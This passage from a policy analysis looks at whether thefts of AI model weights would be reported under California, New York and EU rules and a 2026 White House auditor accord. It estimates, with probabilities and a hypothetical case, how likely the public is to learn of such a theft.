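California's requirement of death or injury leaves a large gap, because a spy who steals a model may never hurt anyone with it. The state also keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. New York's legislature first passed a broader definition that included thefts of weights that showed an increased risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

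The European code is more demanding than the American state laws, so an American company could have to report a theft to the EU that no US law required it to report. Pustozerova and colleagues call the code the EU's most detailed instrument for incident reporting, and point out that it takes into account that companies can't reconstruct everything after an incident. A developer that follows it would have to keep useful records before anything goes wrong.

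### What auditors could find

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord of September 2026. The companies are also supposed to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

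An auditor with access to a developer's logs could provide much better evidence than public silence does. Suppose we put the chance that a developer's weights had been stolen at 20 percent, and an auditor had a 90 percent chance of noticing such a theft. If the audit found nothing, our estimate would fall to about 2 percent. RAND had no such access when it rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's security.

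But the accord doesn't clearly require this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes controls on what the companies' models can do, such as helping with chemical weapons or hacking other systems. An auditor could check all of these controls without looking for signs that a foreign spy had copied the weights. The accord also doesn't promise a public report. To produce useful evidence about theft, the companies would have to ask auditors to examine access to the weights and then publish at least how far back the logs went and whether any copy was missing.

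Suppose a private AI company in San Francisco discovers on 7 December 2026 that someone copied its best model's weights in October, and nobody has been hurt. The federal rule isn't in force, the securities rule doesn't apply, and California's law doesn't require a report without an injury. If the company has signed the European code, it has to tell the AI Office in confidence. It might also tell the FBI, its insurer and any customers whose contracts require it. The public might hear nothing unless one of them discloses the theft or a court case begins. For a theft this recent, a 30 percent chance of publicity is more realistic than 80 percent, and even 30 percent may be too high.
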